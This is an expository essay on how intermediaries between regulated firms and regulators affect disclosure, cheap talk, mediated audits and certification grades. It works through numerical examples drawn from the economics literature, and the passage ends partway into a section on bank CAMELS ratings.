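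Many real certificates have this one-sided form. If plants come in grades A, B and C, a certificate of "at least grade B" does not identify a plant's grade, because grade A plants can also get one. But this certificate and one for grade A are together enough for any obedient rule that never treats a lower grade better than a higher one. The same holds for evidence that a firm can hide but not fake, such as a demonstration of what its equipment can do. Paying for a new test makes a difference to this kind of intermediary only if the test makes some new set of types provable.

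Whitmeyer and Zhang show that if the firm has at least one informative message, meaning one that rules out at least one type, then there is some regulator for which mediation leaves the firm strictly better off than direct disclosure. When the regulator has only two actions, an intermediary never helps without such a message. For the first result, they construct a regulator that gains a little from approving the types that can send the message and loses more from approving the others. The intermediary recommends approval after the informative message and, with a small probability, after every other message. The approval example follows this pattern, with proof of safety as the one informative message.

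"Helps" in these results means "helps the firm." In the construction, direct disclosure would have let the regulator approve only the types it wanted, and every additional approval makes the regulator worse off.

### When the types want different things

The analysis so far assumes that safe and dangerous firms want the same thing from the regulator. Suppose instead that the regulator is deciding whether to install public air sensors at the plant. A safe firm would gain 3 because it can advertise the readings, while a dangerous firm would lose 1. The regulator gains 1 from installing sensors at a dangerous plant and loses 2 from installing them at a safe one. Both types of firm can prove whether they are safe or dangerous.

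Before learning its type, the firm would agree to a rule that puts sensors at every dangerous plant and at three-quarters of the safe ones. Its average gain would be 0.4 × ¾ × 3 − 0.6 × 1 = 0.3, and the regulator would be just willing to follow the rule. But no intermediary can run it, because a firm that learns it is dangerous will keep quiet. If silence leads to sensors, safe firms will stay silent to get them, and if it doesn't, dangerous firms will stay silent to avoid them. Under any rule an intermediary can run, safe firms get sensors at least as often as dangerous ones, so the regulator prefers to install none.

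Whitmeyer and Zhang's general theorem therefore adds a second condition, *compatible action rankings*, which requires that no two types rank a pair of actions strictly in opposite directions. Any list of actions then contains one that is worst for every type, and the intermediary can use it as the penalty for silence. An intermediary can bring about every obedient outcome if and only if provability is complete and rankings are compatible. It also needs both conditions to guarantee the firm its persuasion payoff, except when the types' gains and losses from a pair of actions happen to cancel out exactly on average.

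Mediation can help the firm even when some of its types disagree about which action they want. If two types have exclusive messages and both prefer the same one of two actions, mediation helps the firm for some regulator, whatever the other types want. But if there are only two types and two actions, and the types want opposite actions, mediation never helps, however good the evidence is.

The sensor problem suggests looking for a penalty that both types dislike. An agency has such a penalty if it can withhold the operating licence from a silent firm and is willing to do so.

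### Whose interest the rule serves

The table compares the arrangements in the approval example.

| Arrangement | Safe firms approved | Dangerous firms approved | Approval rate | Regulator's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unverifiable claims | None | None | 0% | 0 |
| Proof shown directly to the regulator | All | None | 40% | 0.4 |
| Intermediary's rule that is best for the firm | All | Two in three | 80% | 0 |
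| Intermediary's rule that is best for the regulator | All | None | 40% | 0.4 |

Under the rule that is best for the firm, every applicant discloses fully to the intermediary. Yet the regulator is no better off than if it had refused every application unread, and worse off than if it had asked firms to show it their certificates directly.

If dangerous firms pass with probability x, the regulator's payoff is 0.4 − 0.6x and the firm's is 0.4 + 0.6x. Any x from 0 to 2/3 satisfies all the conditions, so incentives do not determine x within that range, and whoever writes the rule has to choose it. Raising x increases the firm's payoff by the same amount that it reduces the regulator's.

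A regulator that wrote the rule would set x at zero. Safe firms would still submit their certificates. Dangerous firms would gain nothing by confessing, and would not bother if filing took any effort. The regulator would then have full information without the intermediary having full disclosure, the reverse of what happens under the firm's favourite rule. Because the regulator can identify dangerous firms by their failure to file, a low response rate from them does not mean the rule has failed.

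The regulator may want the dangerous firms' files for other reasons, for instance because they show which valves leak. If the burden of filing is equivalent to 0.05 for a firm, the intermediary could get the files by setting x slightly above 0.05. The regulator would then lose about 0.03 per applicant, which it can compare with the value of knowing which valves leak.

The regulator's preferred rule gives it only what it would get from direct disclosure. *Evidence Games* (Hart, Kremer and Perry, 2017) reaches a similar conclusion in a more general setting, where an agent holds pieces of verifiable evidence and always wants a higher reward. It finds that, under natural conditions on the evidence, the outcome is the same whether the principal sets the reward after seeing the evidence or commits to a reward policy beforehand. A regulator in that position gains nothing from being able to commit,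 so using an intermediary to commit on its behalf would not help either.

When the firm has no certificate but its conduct can reveal what it knows, an intermediary that works for the regulator can be valuable. *Bayesian Elicitation* (Whitmeyer, 2019) describes a head office that wants to close a branch if it is not viable, and believes that two in three branches are viable. The branch manager knows whether the branch is viable and must decide whether to buy new equipment, which is worth buying only if it is. Above all, the manager wants the branch to stay open. If head office watches the decision, the manager of an unviable branch buys the equipment too, so head office learns nothing. It keeps every branch open and is right two-thirds of the time.

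Suppose a middle manager watches the branch instead. The middle manager reports "fine" if the branch invests, and otherwise reports "fine" or "bad" with equal probability. The manager of a failing branch gets 3 from saving the money and staying open, 1 from saving it and closing, and 2 from wasting it and staying open. Not investing is now worth 2 on average, the same as pretending, so the branch manager stops pretending. Head office closes half the failing branches and is right five-sixths of the time.

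This intermediary also lets half the bad cases through, but in return head office gets information it could not otherwise have. In the approval example, the leniency gave the regulator nothing it could use. Whitmeyer proves that when the receiver has two actions and cares about the sender's conduct only for what it reveals, a well-chosen filter serves the receiver as well as a binding promise about how the receiver will respond.

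### Can the firm manage without an intermediary?

*From Design to Disclosure* (Ali, Kleiner and Zhang, 2024) shows that in some settings a firm can do without the intermediary. It can reach its persuasion payoff, or come as close to it as it likes, by making vague but true statements directly to the other side. The paper's applications include a buyer facing a monopolist, a customer facing an insurer, and a politician with a veto facing someone who proposes policies. In each case the informed party can prove any true statement of the form "my type is in this set". The result depends on three assumptions.

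1. The informed party never strictly gains by revealing its type completely. A buyer who proves exactly what a product is worth to it will pay exactly that.
2. Every statement has a worst-case type, meaning a type that nobody who could make the statement would want to be taken for. The other side can then answer an unexpected statement by assuming the worst.
3. Types vary continuously, and small adjustments to the other side's beliefs are enough to settle its choice between actions that it would otherwise find equally good.

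Under these assumptions, direct disclosure has equilibria that approximately achieve every pair of average payoffs that information design can produce. Only the averages match, so particular types may do better or worse than under information design.

The third assumption is needed because a firm choosing its own message cannot randomise between statements as the intermediary does. If one statement leads to a better result, the firm will always choose it. With a continuous range of types, the firm doesn't need to randomise. Where a scheme treats 2/3 of a group leniently, the firm can divide the group into many narrow bands and have two bands in every three make the favourable statement.

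With only two types, this is impossible. Suppose the project from the previous section, worth 10 to the regulator, costs the firm 2 with probability 0.6 and 6 with probability 0.4, and the firm can prove either cost. An uninformed regulator offers 2, for an expected gain of 0.6 × 8 = 4.8, because offering 6 would gain it only 4. An intermediary could lead the regulator to offer 6 to every high-cost firm and two-thirds of the low-cost ones, giving the firm an average profit of 1.6. Under direct disclosure, every low-cost firm would make whichever statement drew the higher offer. The regulator would then offer 2 again, and the firm's profit would be zero. Ali and colleagues give the same kind of example for a buyer, and show that the problem shrinks as the number of types grows and each becomes less likely.

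The approval example also breaks the first assumption, because a safe firm gains by revealing itself. Titova and Zhang (2025), in *Persuasion with Verifiable Information*, drop this assumption and consider only the outcome that is best for the informed party. They find that direct disclosure always reaches this outcome if the other side has two actions and types vary continuously, so the informed party does not need an intermediary for it.

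Suppose that each plant has a safety score spread evenly between 0 and 1, and that plants scoring 0.6 or more are safe. Firms with a score of at least 0.2 prove only that fact. They make up 80 per cent of applicants, and half of them are safe, so the regulator is willing to approve them all. If a firm makes any other statement that is consistent with a dangerous score, the regulator assumes the score is dangerous and refuses. The firm gets 0.8 and the regulator gets 0, as they would with the intermediary, but without anyone committing to anything. With a finite number of scores, the firm falls short of 0.8 by less than the probability of a single borderline score. When the regulator has three or more actions, the result also requires that every type do at least as well under the scheme as it would by revealing itself.

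Arieli and Stewart (2026), in *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment*, consider a firm that does not yet know its plant's condition. The firm designs its own tests, runs them in private and discloses only the results it likes, while the regulator does not know how many tests it could run. They prove that the firm can still get its persuasion payoff if it can always run at least one test and the regulator has some response to unexpected disclosures that is bad enough for the firm.

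Suppose the firm can test its plant twice. It chooses a test that a safe plant always passes and a dangerous plant passes 42 per cent of the time, runs it both times, and shows the regulator a pass if it gets one. A dangerous plant passes at least once with probability 1 − 0.58², or about 2/3. The regulator discounts the pass because it suspects that the firm may be hiding a failure, but it still approves.

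These results weaken the firm's case for an intermediary more than the regulator's. Neither method works for sensors, because there is no worst-case type for the regulator to assume when a firm stays silent about them. Where direct disclosure works for the firm, it usually has many equilibria. The safety-score example has another equilibrium in which the regulator treats every vague statement as an admission of danger, every firm reveals its score, and the regulator gets 0.4. Similarly, Ali and colleagues note that if insurers are allowed to use customers' genetic tests, disclosure can leave the customer better or worse off than a ban would, depending on the equilibrium. An agency can try to influence which equilibrium emerges by announcing what it will accept. If it asks for proof of a score of at least 0.6 and refuses every firm that offers less, safe firms will supply the proof without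 an intermediary.

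## When the firm can only assert: random summaries, inspections and contracts

Many firms have no certificate to show and can only state their costs or risks. An intermediary was no use to the river plant when the plant had no land survey, but it can help if the firm wants to exaggerate only a little, or if too good an impression would hurt the firm. It can also help a regulator that can inspect the firm afterwards but cannot be relied on to do so.

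### A firm that exaggerates a little

Suppose the regulator sets a plant's discharge limit somewhere between 0 and 1. The right limit is θ, which only the plant knows and which is equally likely to fall anywhere in the range. The plant wants a limit of θ + b, where b is its bias. Each side's loss is the squared distance between the actual limit and the one it wants. This is the uniform case of the model in Crawford and Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), on which most later work on cheap talk builds.

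Let b be 0.1. If the regulator believed the plant's figure, every plant would add 0.1 to it, so the regulator cannot rely on exact reports. Crawford and Sobel show that in equilibrium the firm in effect reports only which of several intervals its type lies in. Here the best equilibrium with a single message has two intervals. Plants below 0.3 say "low" and get a limit of 0.15, and plants above 0.3 say "high" and get 0.65. A plant at exactly 0.3 wants 0.4, halfway between the two limits, so it doesn't mind which it gets, and plants on either side prefer to tell the truth.

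Three intervals would give the regulator more information, but they do not fit in the range. Because plants have an incentive to overstate, each interval has to be longer than the one below it by 4b, or 0.4. Otherwise some plants just below a boundary would claim to be above it. Three intervals would therefore need a total length of more than 1.2, but the range is only 1.

If the plant says nothing, the regulator sets the limit at 0.5 and its expected loss is 1/12, or 0.0833. With the two intervals, the loss is (0.3³ + 0.7³)/12, or 0.0308.

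### What a random summary adds

To improve on direct reporting here, an intermediary has to add noise to the plant's report. Passing the report on unchanged or making it coarser adds nothing because, as Goltsman, Hörner and colleagues point out in *Mediation, arbitration and negotiation* (2009), the plant could make its own report coarser. A summary that sorts plants into "high", "medium" and "low" is therefore no better than asking each plant to sort itself.

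Blume, Board and Kawamura (2007), in *Noisy talk*, work out an example for b = 0.1. Put in terms of an intermediary, one time in 126 it ignores the report and recommends a limit of 0.1. The rest of the time it recommends

- 0.1 if the plant reports a figure below 0.04,
- 0.18 if the figure is between 0.04 and 0.32,
- 0.66 if the figure is higher.

The noise makes a third interval possible. Without it, a regulator that received the lowest recommendation would know that θ was below 0.04 and would set the limit at 0.02. Plants in that range want limits between 0.1 and 0.14, so almost all of them would do better by claiming to be in the next interval. With the noise, 16 per cent of the plants that get the lowest recommendation get it because the intermediary ignored their reports. The right limit for those plants is 0.52 on average, which raises the average for the whole group to 0.1. The regulator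 is then willing to set 0.1, and plants below 0.04 are content with it. The boundaries hold because a plant at 0.04 wants 0.14, halfway between 0.1 and 0.18, and a plant at 0.32 wants 0.42, halfway between 0.18 and 0.66.

The noise also increases the regulator's loss. Blume and colleagues calculate that the finer intervals alone would reduce the loss from 0.0308 to 0.0280. The ignored reports raise it to 0.0285, and the regulator's inability to tell which reports were ignored raises it further to 0.0300.

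Goltsman and colleagues prove that no intermediary can do better than that. When b is at most 1/2, the lowest loss possible with an intermediary is b(1 − b)/3, which is 0.0300 for b = 0.1. If the regulator's loss without any communication is scaled to 100, its loss is 37 with direct talk and 36 with the best intermediary. Its typical error falls from about 0.176 with direct talk to 0.173 with the intermediary. Even this gain requires the designer to know the bias quite precisely, because the right amount of noise depends on it. At b = 1/8, for example, the right amount is zero and the intermediary does no better than a single direct message.

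The regulator may not need the intermediary. Goltsman and colleagues show that when b is 1/8 or less, two rounds of direct talk do just as well, using a method that Krishna and Morgan devised in 2004. For b = 0.1, the method works as follows.

1. The plant says whether θ is below 0.2. If it is, the regulator sets the limit at 0.1.
2. If not, the two sides draw lots in a way that neither can rig. For example, each names a whole number from 1 to 9 at the same moment, and they look at the remainder when the sum is divided by nine.
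3. With probability 4/9 the conversation ends there, and the regulator sets the limit at 0.6.
4. Otherwise the plant says whether θ is above 0.4, and the regulator sets the limit at 0.7 or 0.3.

A plant just below 0.2 does not claim to be above 0.2, because the talk might break off and leave the plant with 0.6. The regulator's expected loss is again 0.0300.

The intermediary is more useful when the two sides disagree more. With b between 1/8 and 1/2, no fixed number of rounds of direct talk can match it. When b is at least 1/4, a single direct message conveys nothing, but Blume and colleagues find that adding any amount of noise lets it convey some information. They trace the idea to Roger Myerson, who described a carrier pigeon that arrives only half the time. The sender releases it in only one of two situations, so if no pigeon arrives, the receiver cannot tell whether it got lost or never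 set out. Because of that doubt, the two can communicate, which they could not do if the pigeon always arrived.

The table gives the regulator's expected loss for several levels of bias. The last column is for a regulator that can bind itself to a rule.

| Bias b | Silence | Best single message | Best intermediary | Binding cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.0833 | 0.0159 | 0.0158 | 0.0023 |
| 0.1 | 0.0833 | 0.0308 | 0.0300 | 0.0087 |
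| 0.2 | 0.0833 | 0.0608 | 0.0533 | 0.0293 |
| 0.3 | 0.0833 | 0.0833 | 0.0700 | 0.0540 |
| 0.4 | 0.0833 | 0.0833 | 0.0800 | 0.0747 |

The binding cap is the best rule for an arbitrator, whose decision the regulator must accept. Goltsman and colleagues show that the arbitrator should use no noise and let the plant choose its own limit, up to a maximum of 1 − b. When b is 0.1, most plants get 0.1 more than they should, and the regulator loses only 0.01 on each. The plants do better too, with an expected loss under 0.003, compared with 0.04 under the best intermediary. A regulator that can commit to a cap, or hand the decision to someone who can, should do that before it considers a noisy intermediary.

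Unlike in the approval example, the regulator and the plant have the same interest in making the intermediary work well. As long as the regulator is free to disregard the recommendation, the plant's expected loss before it learns its type equals the regulator's expected loss plus b², whatever the rule.

### When a good impression can go too far

The plant above wants a different limit depending on its type, but many firms want the same thing whatever their type, such as more sales or a higher price. Corrao and Dai identify which of these firms an intermediary can help even when it cannot check their reports.

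Their main example is a seller on an online platform. Suppose the product is a laptop that suits either gamers or designers, and only the seller knows which. There are three potential buyers, two gamers and one designer. The laptop is worth 1 to a buyer it suits and nothing to anyone else, and it costs 1/3, so each buyer buys if the chance that it suits them is at least 1/3. Buyers initially believe it suits designers with probability 0.2, so the two gamers buy and the designer doesn't.

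The seller wants buyers to think the chance is between 1/3 and 2/3, because then all three buy. It can't achieve this by talking to them directly. If some message produced three sales, the seller would send it whatever the truth, and buyers would learn nothing from it. The seller can get at most two sales by talking to buyers directly.

The platform can do better with this rule.

| Seller's report | "Suits gamers" (2 sales) | "Could suit either" (3 sales) | "Suits designers" (1 sale) |
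|---|---|---|---|
| It suits gamers | 2/3 | 1/3 | Never |
| It suits designers | Never | 2/3 | 1/3 |

Either report leads to 7/3 sales on average, so the seller has no reason to lie. After "could suit either", the chance that the laptop suits designers is exactly 1/3, and all three buyers buy. The seller gains a third of a sale on average, and the buyers' combined surplus rises from 0.93 with no information to 1.02. If the platform could verify the product, the seller would make 2.6 sales.

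The rule is credible here because the seller loses a sale when the announcement is "suits designers". A seller that reports "designers" has a better chance of making three sales but also risks making only one. Corrao and Dai show that, in general, honesty requires zero covariance between the firm's payoff and the probability the receiver assigns to any given type after seeing the summary. The condition for direct talk is stricter, because every message the firm uses must give it the same payoff.

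This leads to a test for whether an intermediary is worth having. The intermediary can help if, as the regulator's belief moves in one direction from where it is now, the firm's payoff first rises above what direct talk can achieve at the current belief and then falls below it. The payoff at each point must be one that direct talk could produce if the regulator started from that belief. Corrao and Dai call this condition directional improvability. When the regulator has a finite number of actions, the test is exact for almost every starting belief. The laptop passes because the seller gets three sales at a probability of 1/3 and only one at a probability of 1. The river plant fails because it always does better when the regulator believes more firmly that its costs are high.

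A regulated firm is most likely to pass the test when the regulator has several options and would do nothing if in doubt. Corrao and Dai analyse a lobbyist facing a policymaker who can keep the status quo or adopt one of several active policies. The lobbyist wants the policymaker to be sure enough to act, but also prefers some active policies to others. The more harm a wrong policy would do, the wider the range of starting beliefs at which an intermediary helps. The test concerns only the firm's payoff, so the regulator has to work out separately whether it gains too.

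### Inspections that stop when everyone is honest

A regulator can sometimes check a firm's claim. Suppose it commissions a clean-up from a plant. Removing q tonnes of pollutant is worth 2√q to the regulator and costs the plant either 1 or 2 per tonne, with equal probability. Afterwards the regulator can pay 0.1 for an inspection that reveals the true cost, and the contract can include a fine of 0.5, paid to the regulator.

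A regulator that knew the cost would order 1 tonne from a low-cost plant and 1/4 of a tonne from a high-cost one, and would gain 0.75 on average. A regulator that does not know the cost and never inspects faces the problem Baron and Myerson analysed. Its best policy is to cut the high-cost order to 1/9 of a tonne and leave the low-cost plant a rent of 1/9, which lowers its average gain to 0.667.

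If the regulator could bind itself to inspect about 41 per cent of the plants that claim high costs, the expected fine would wipe out the profit from lying. The regulator could then order about 0.21 tonnes from high-cost plants, pay no rent and gain 0.727. Without that commitment, low-cost plants still lie. If every claim of high costs were true, an inspection would cost 0.1 and never uncover a lie, so the regulator would want to skip it, and low-cost plants can see this coming.

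A contract cannot easily force the regulator to inspect. Pollrich notes in *Mediated audits* (2017) that if the policy is to inspect at random, anyone would find it very hard to check whether the regulator is following it. It may also be impossible to tell whether an inspector made any real effort.

The regulator will inspect only if it expects to catch someone. Fahad Khalil studied this problem in 1997 for a regulator that offers a *menu*, a list of contracts from which the plant picks one. Here the menu would be 1 tonne for a payment of 1, or 1/4 of a tonne for a payment of 0.5. A low-cost plant breaks even on the large job and makes 0.25 on the small one if it isn't inspected. In equilibrium a quarter of the low-cost plants take the small job, so one small job in five belongs to a low-cost plant. An inspection then brings in an average of 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 in fines, which just covers its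 cost. The regulator inspects half the small jobs, enough to make low-cost plants indifferent between the two contracts. Its gain is 0.688, slightly more than without inspections.

### Drawing the contract at random

Pollrich shows that the regulator can do better with an intermediary that chooses the contract. The plant reports its cost to the intermediary in confidence, and the intermediary draws a contract at random, with odds that depend on the report. The regulator sees the contract but not the report, so the contract serves as a summary of the report. The regulator decides whether to inspect after the plant has done the work.

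An earlier version, also called *Mediated Audits* (Pollrich, 2015), shows how to turn a menu with random inspections into a better scheme of this kind. In the clean-up example, the new rule is as follows.

- After a low-cost report, the intermediary assigns the large job with probability 7/8, for a payment of 1.036. With probability 1/8 it assigns the small job with a fine clause and recommends an inspection.
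- After a high-cost report, it assigns the small job with the fine clause half the time and recommends an inspection. The other half of the time it assigns the small job without the clause and recommends no inspection.

The fine applies to any plant that an inspection finds to have low costs. As with the menu, one in five of the plants with the fine clause has low costs, so the regulator is willing to inspect. A low-cost plant that reports honestly makes 0.036 if it draws the large job and loses 0.25 if it draws the inspected job, which averages zero. If it lies, it makes 0.25 half the time and loses 0.25 the other half, which also averages zero, so it is willing to be honest.

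The regulator now gains 0.703. The improvement comes from the low-cost plants that took the small job under the menu and escaped inspection. They made up one in eight low-cost plants, and the regulator got only 1/4 of a tonne from them. The intermediary gives these plants the large job instead.

A menu could not do this, because every low-cost plant would pick the best of the three contracts for itself, the small job without the fine clause. The intermediary lets the plant choose only between two lotteries, and the one with a chance of the safest contract also carries the greater risk of inspection.

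The regulator can raise its gain slightly further, to about 0.708, by ordering less from high-cost plants and inspecting fewer of them. Pollrich proves that the best scheme needs at most one more contract than there are types, so with two types it needs at most three.

| Arrangement | Regulator's expected gain |
|---|---|
| No inspections | 0.667 |
| Menu, with inspections at the regulator's discretion | 0.688 |
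| Best contracts drawn by an intermediary | 0.708 |
| Binding promise to inspect | 0.727 |
| Regulator knows the cost | 0.750 |

### When inspection pays

Inspections are worthwhile only if the fine is large enough. In this example, a regulator that can make binding promises would inspect whenever the fine was above 0.1. Without such promises, the fine has to exceed about 0.32, even with the best intermediary. Pollrich shows that, in general, the best scheme has no inspections unless inspecting a plant chosen at random from the whole population would bring in more in fines than it costs.

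The intermediary is useful only when fines are heavy enough for occasional inspections to be a sufficient deterrent. Pollrich's own example has the same benefits and production costs but an inspection cost of 0.01. Inspections become worthwhile there at a fine of about 0.076. From that threshold up to about 0.239, the best scheme is to inspect every plant that reports high costs, and a simple menu does equally well. Above 0.239, the best scheme is to inspect only some of those plants, and a menu does worse.

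Pollrich concludes in *The Maximum Punishment Principle and Precision of Audits under Limited Commitment* (2015) that a regulator that cannot commit, unlike one that can, may also gain from a smaller fine or a less accurate inspection, because both can give it more reason to inspect. One likely explanation is that an inaccurate inspection sometimes leads to a fine for an honest plant, so inspecting can bring in money even if nobody lies, though fining honest plants is a reason against such inspections.

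Even with perfectly accurate inspections, the scheme fines firms that have told the truth. In the clean-up example, one low-cost plant in eight draws the inspected job after reporting its cost honestly, and pays 0.5 when the inspector confirms its report. The higher payment for the large job compensates low-cost plants on average, but such a fine would be hard to defend in court or in the press. An agency might do better to write the fine into the contract as a price adjustment. The plant also has to be bound by the contract it draws, since a low-cost plant that drew the inspected job would rather walk away.

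The example also assumes that the regulator keeps the fines. If they go to the treasury instead, a regulator that cares only about its own budget has no reason to inspect any plant. It would need some other reward for catching plants that hide low costs.

### Why noise helps a regulator that cannot commit

The advantage over a menu also appears outside inspections. In 2001 Helmut Bester and Roland Strausz studied a firm reporting directly to a regulator (in their terms, an agent reporting to a principal) that cannot commit to all its later decisions. They found that the regulator needs to offer only as many contracts as there are types of firm, and that each type picks the contract meant for it with positive probability, though not necessarily every time. *Contracting with Imperfect Commitment and Noisy Communication* (Bester and Strausz, 2003) allows a device or an intermediary to garble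 the report before it reaches the regulator.

In their example, an employer pays a worker a wage and then sets the speed of work. Workers are of two equally likely types, and the employer would ideally run the second type four times as fast as the first. With direct reports, the employer's payoff is at most 27.5. Half of first-type workers claim to be second-type, so a third of all second-type claims are false. With the best noisy device, every worker reports truthfully to the device, which passes on about 20 per cent of first-type reports as second-type. Only 17 per cent of the second-type messages the employer receives are then wrong, and the payoff rises to about 28.7.

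In this case, noise leaves the employer better informed. A worker will randomize between the two messages only if exactly indifferent between them, so the employer has to set wages that maintain this indifference. If a device randomizes instead, the truthful report only has to be at least as good for the worker, on average, as the false one.

Bester and Strausz also show that if there are n types, the device never needs more than 2n − 1 messages, and often needs only n. Their method covers a series of short-term contracts, where the ratchet effect arises. It relies on an assumption about how the firm's preferences vary with its type. Inspections with fines violate that assumption, so Pollrich had to find the best scheme another way.

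### Could negotiated rulemaking do this?

Pollrich suggests that an agency could put mediated contracts into practice through negotiated rulemaking. The Congressional Research Service's *Negotiated Rulemaking* describes this as a process in which federal agencies and affected parties work in a committee towards a consensus that can become a proposed rule. The Administrative Conference of the United States' guide, *Negotiated Rulemaking Act*, explains that the law provides for a neutral facilitator or mediator to assist the committee.

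The resemblance is only partial. Pollrich's intermediary has to keep the firm's report from the regulator, but a negotiating committee must include at least one agency representative. The committee must also comply with the Federal Advisory Committee Act, which generally requires open meetings. A facilitator might still hear firms in private, but the outcome is a proposed rule for everyone it covers, and the process does not draw any one firm's terms by lot. Schuck and Kochevar's *Reg Neg Redux* also describes recent use of the procedure as infrequent, so an agency would have little recent practice to build on.

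The 2015 version suggests, more practically, that the regulator hire consultants to negotiate the contract with the firm and then advise on whether to inspect. This is closer to the model, as long as the consultants follow odds fixed in advance and do not tell the regulator what the firm said.

### Giving the inspections to someone else

A simpler remedy is to take the decision to inspect away from the regulator. Pollrich cites a 1989 paper on income tax by Nahum Melumad and Dilip Mookherjee. They show that a government that cannot commit to an audit policy can do as well as one that can if it gives an independent agency authority over audits and keeps control of the agency's budget.

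In the clean-up example, the regulator skips inspections because it saves 0.1 each time. If an agency receives money for inspections and cannot keep it or spend it on anything else, it saves nothing by skipping them. If its own rewards also depend on carrying out inspections, it will keep inspecting even when every plant is honest. It would need a budget of about 0.02 per plant. The regulator must still commit not to take the money back once the reports are in, but outsiders can check a budget much more easily than they can check whether inspections are really random.

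Pollrich questions how much of the reported benefit of separate audit agencies is due to the lack of commitment, because the studies compare delegation only with simple menus. If Melumad and Mookherjee's result carries over to the clean-up example, delegation leaves the regulator about 0.04 better off than the best menu, but only about 0.02 better off than the best intermediary. On these figures, roughly half the apparent advantage of delegation comes from comparing it with a menu instead of an intermediary.

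The other half is still worth having, and delegation is easier to run because it needs no lottery over contracts and the regulator can read every report. It also avoids fining honest plants, because the agency can keep inspecting even if it finds no low-cost plants. The main risk is that the agency's inspectors collude with the plants. A regulator that cannot rule this out, or cannot protect the agency's budget, has more reason to consider an intermediary, although an intermediary can be bribed too.

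## Decide how much the summary says and whether taking part is voluntary

An intermediary that has measured a firm exactly can report an exact score, a broad grade, a pass or fail, or a single figure for a whole industry. The regulator should get exact scores if every firm must take part and none can influence the measurement. If taking part is voluntary, exact scores deter firms with middling results, and the regulator can end up knowing less than it would from a vaguer report.

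### Why a vaguer grade can be more informative

Harbaugh and Rasmusen (2018), in *Coarse Grades*, model a certifier whose only aim is to inform the public. Suppose each firm knows its own quality, which is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and the certifier measures quality perfectly. Each firm earns an amount equal to the quality the public expects of it, given its grade or lack of one. The time and trouble of getting certified reduce that amount by 0.3.

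The certifier wants to minimise the remaining variance, which is the average squared gap between a firm's true quality and the public's estimate. Without certification, the public's estimate is 0.5 for every firm and the variance is 1/12, or 0.083.

With exact scores, only firms above some level x apply. The public values the rest at their average, x/2. A firm at x earns x − 0.3 if it applies and x/2 if it does not, so it is indifferent when

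x − 0.3 = x/2, or x = 0.6.

The public learns the exact quality of every firm above 0.6 and values all the others at 0.3. The remaining variance is 0.6³/12 = 0.018.

Now suppose the certifier gives every firm between 0.3 and 0.6 the same grade, "pass", and keeps exact scores for firms above 0.6. The public values a firm with a pass at 0.45 and an uncertified firm at 0.15. Since

0.45 − 0.3 = 0.15,

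firms between 0.3 and 0.6 are just willing to apply. Firms above 0.6 still gain by applying, and firms below 0.3 stay away because they would fail. The remaining variance is 2 × 0.3³/12 = 0.0045, a quarter of what it was with exact scores.

In this example the vaguer grade loses no detail, because the firms that share it would not have applied for an exact score. With other distributions of quality, the certifier may have to move some exactly scored firms into the pass group to make a pass worth having. Harbaugh and Rasmusen prove that some coarseness is still worthwhile whenever certification costs anything. They start with a very narrow pass band just below the exact scores. The firms in it were previously the best of the uncertified group, so the public badly underestimated them. Because the band is narrow, the public's estimate of these firms is now almost right, and its estimates of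 the few firms that lose their exact scores become only slightly less accurate.

### Pass or fail

Harbaugh and Rasmusen also prove that the best scheme is always either pass-fail or the mixed scheme above, which they call "honors" grading. The table gives the remaining variance for several certification costs when quality is uniformly distributed.

| Cost of certification | Exact scores | Pass-fail | Pass grade, with exact scores at the top |
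|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0007 | 0.0208 | 0.0002 |
| 0.2 | 0.0053 | 0.0208 | 0.0013 |
| 0.3 | 0.0180 | 0.0208 | 0.0045 |
| 0.4 | 0.0427 | 0.0208 | 0.0107 |

Pass-fail does better than the mixed scheme when most firms are low quality. If the number of firms falls in a straight line from the lowest quality to the highest, pass-fail wins once certification costs more than about 0.41. Giving the best firms their own scores takes them out of the pass group, which makes a pass less valuable. The certifier then has to raise the pass mark to keep firms applying, which leaves more firms unsorted.

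When most firms are good, a scheme that reports exact scores can attract no applicants. If the number of firms rises linearly with quality, firms below quality x average 2x/3, so a firm at x gains only x/3 by revealing its quality. If applying costs 0.4, nobody applies, and the variance stays at 0.056. A pass mark of 0.62 would attract every firm above it, 62 per cent of the total, and cut the variance to about 0.015.

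Several broad grades can be best when the public already expects more of some firms than of others. Harbaugh and Rasmusen mention the LEED scheme for buildings, which has four levels. A firm with a good reputation may not bother to seek a "Silver" rating, while a firm with a bad reputation may be glad to have one.

### What the extra information costs

Harbaugh and Rasmusen's certifier cares only about information, but a regulator should also count what firms spend. In the uniform example, firms earn 0.5 on average before costs under any scheme, because the public's estimates are right on average. Certification costs them an average of 0.12 with exact scores, when 40 per cent apply, and 0.21 with the pass grade, when 70 per cent do. Only firms below 0.6 bear the increase, and each ends up with 0.15 instead of 0.3. Those between 0.3 and 0.6 apply because the public now thinks worse of firms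 that don't. A cheaper test might be a better remedy, because exact scores would be as informative as the pass grade if certification cost 0.19 instead of 0.3.

The grade also has to stay vague. A firm with a quality of 0.59 gets a pass worth 0.45, so it would rather publish its exact score. If firms can do this, the pass group unravels from the top, just as the plants with boiler certificates did. The weaker firms then stop applying, and the variance returns to 0.018. The certifier must therefore withhold exact scores from the firms or forbid them to publish. It must also resist publishing the scores itself once the firms have applied.

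### Voluntary and compulsory labels

If firms avoid exact scores, voluntary labels should be vaguer than compulsory ones. Harbaugh and Rasmusen found that only 5 of 174 voluntary environmental labels in OECD countries gave exact scores or more than a few grades, compared with all 5 compulsory labels. In the United States, the voluntary Energy Star label shows only that a product meets a standard, while the compulsory EnergyGuide label gives its energy use and expected running cost.

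Five compulsory labels are a small sample, and voluntary certifiers may have other reasons to be vague. Certifiers funded by firms' fees can sell more certifications if almost every firm qualifies. Another possible reason is that shoppers find simple labels easier to use, but there is some evidence against this. After a 2005 law required the Federal Trade Commission to consider replacing the EnergyGuide figures with stars, the commission ran tests and concluded that consumers learned most from exact information on energy costs.

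Compulsion would reduce the variance in the example to zero, at a cost of 0.3 for every firm. It works well when the tester does not need the firm's help, as when a laboratory buys a refrigerator in a shop, but less well when the firm supplies the evidence.

### Publishing what bank supervisors find

Bank supervision is compulsory but relies heavily on what banks tell their examiners. American supervisors rate each bank from 1 (best) to 5 on six aspects of its condition, including capital and sensitivity to market risk, and combine these into an overall rating called CAMELS. They share the rating with the bank's top management but not with the public, and the bank is not allowed to publish it.

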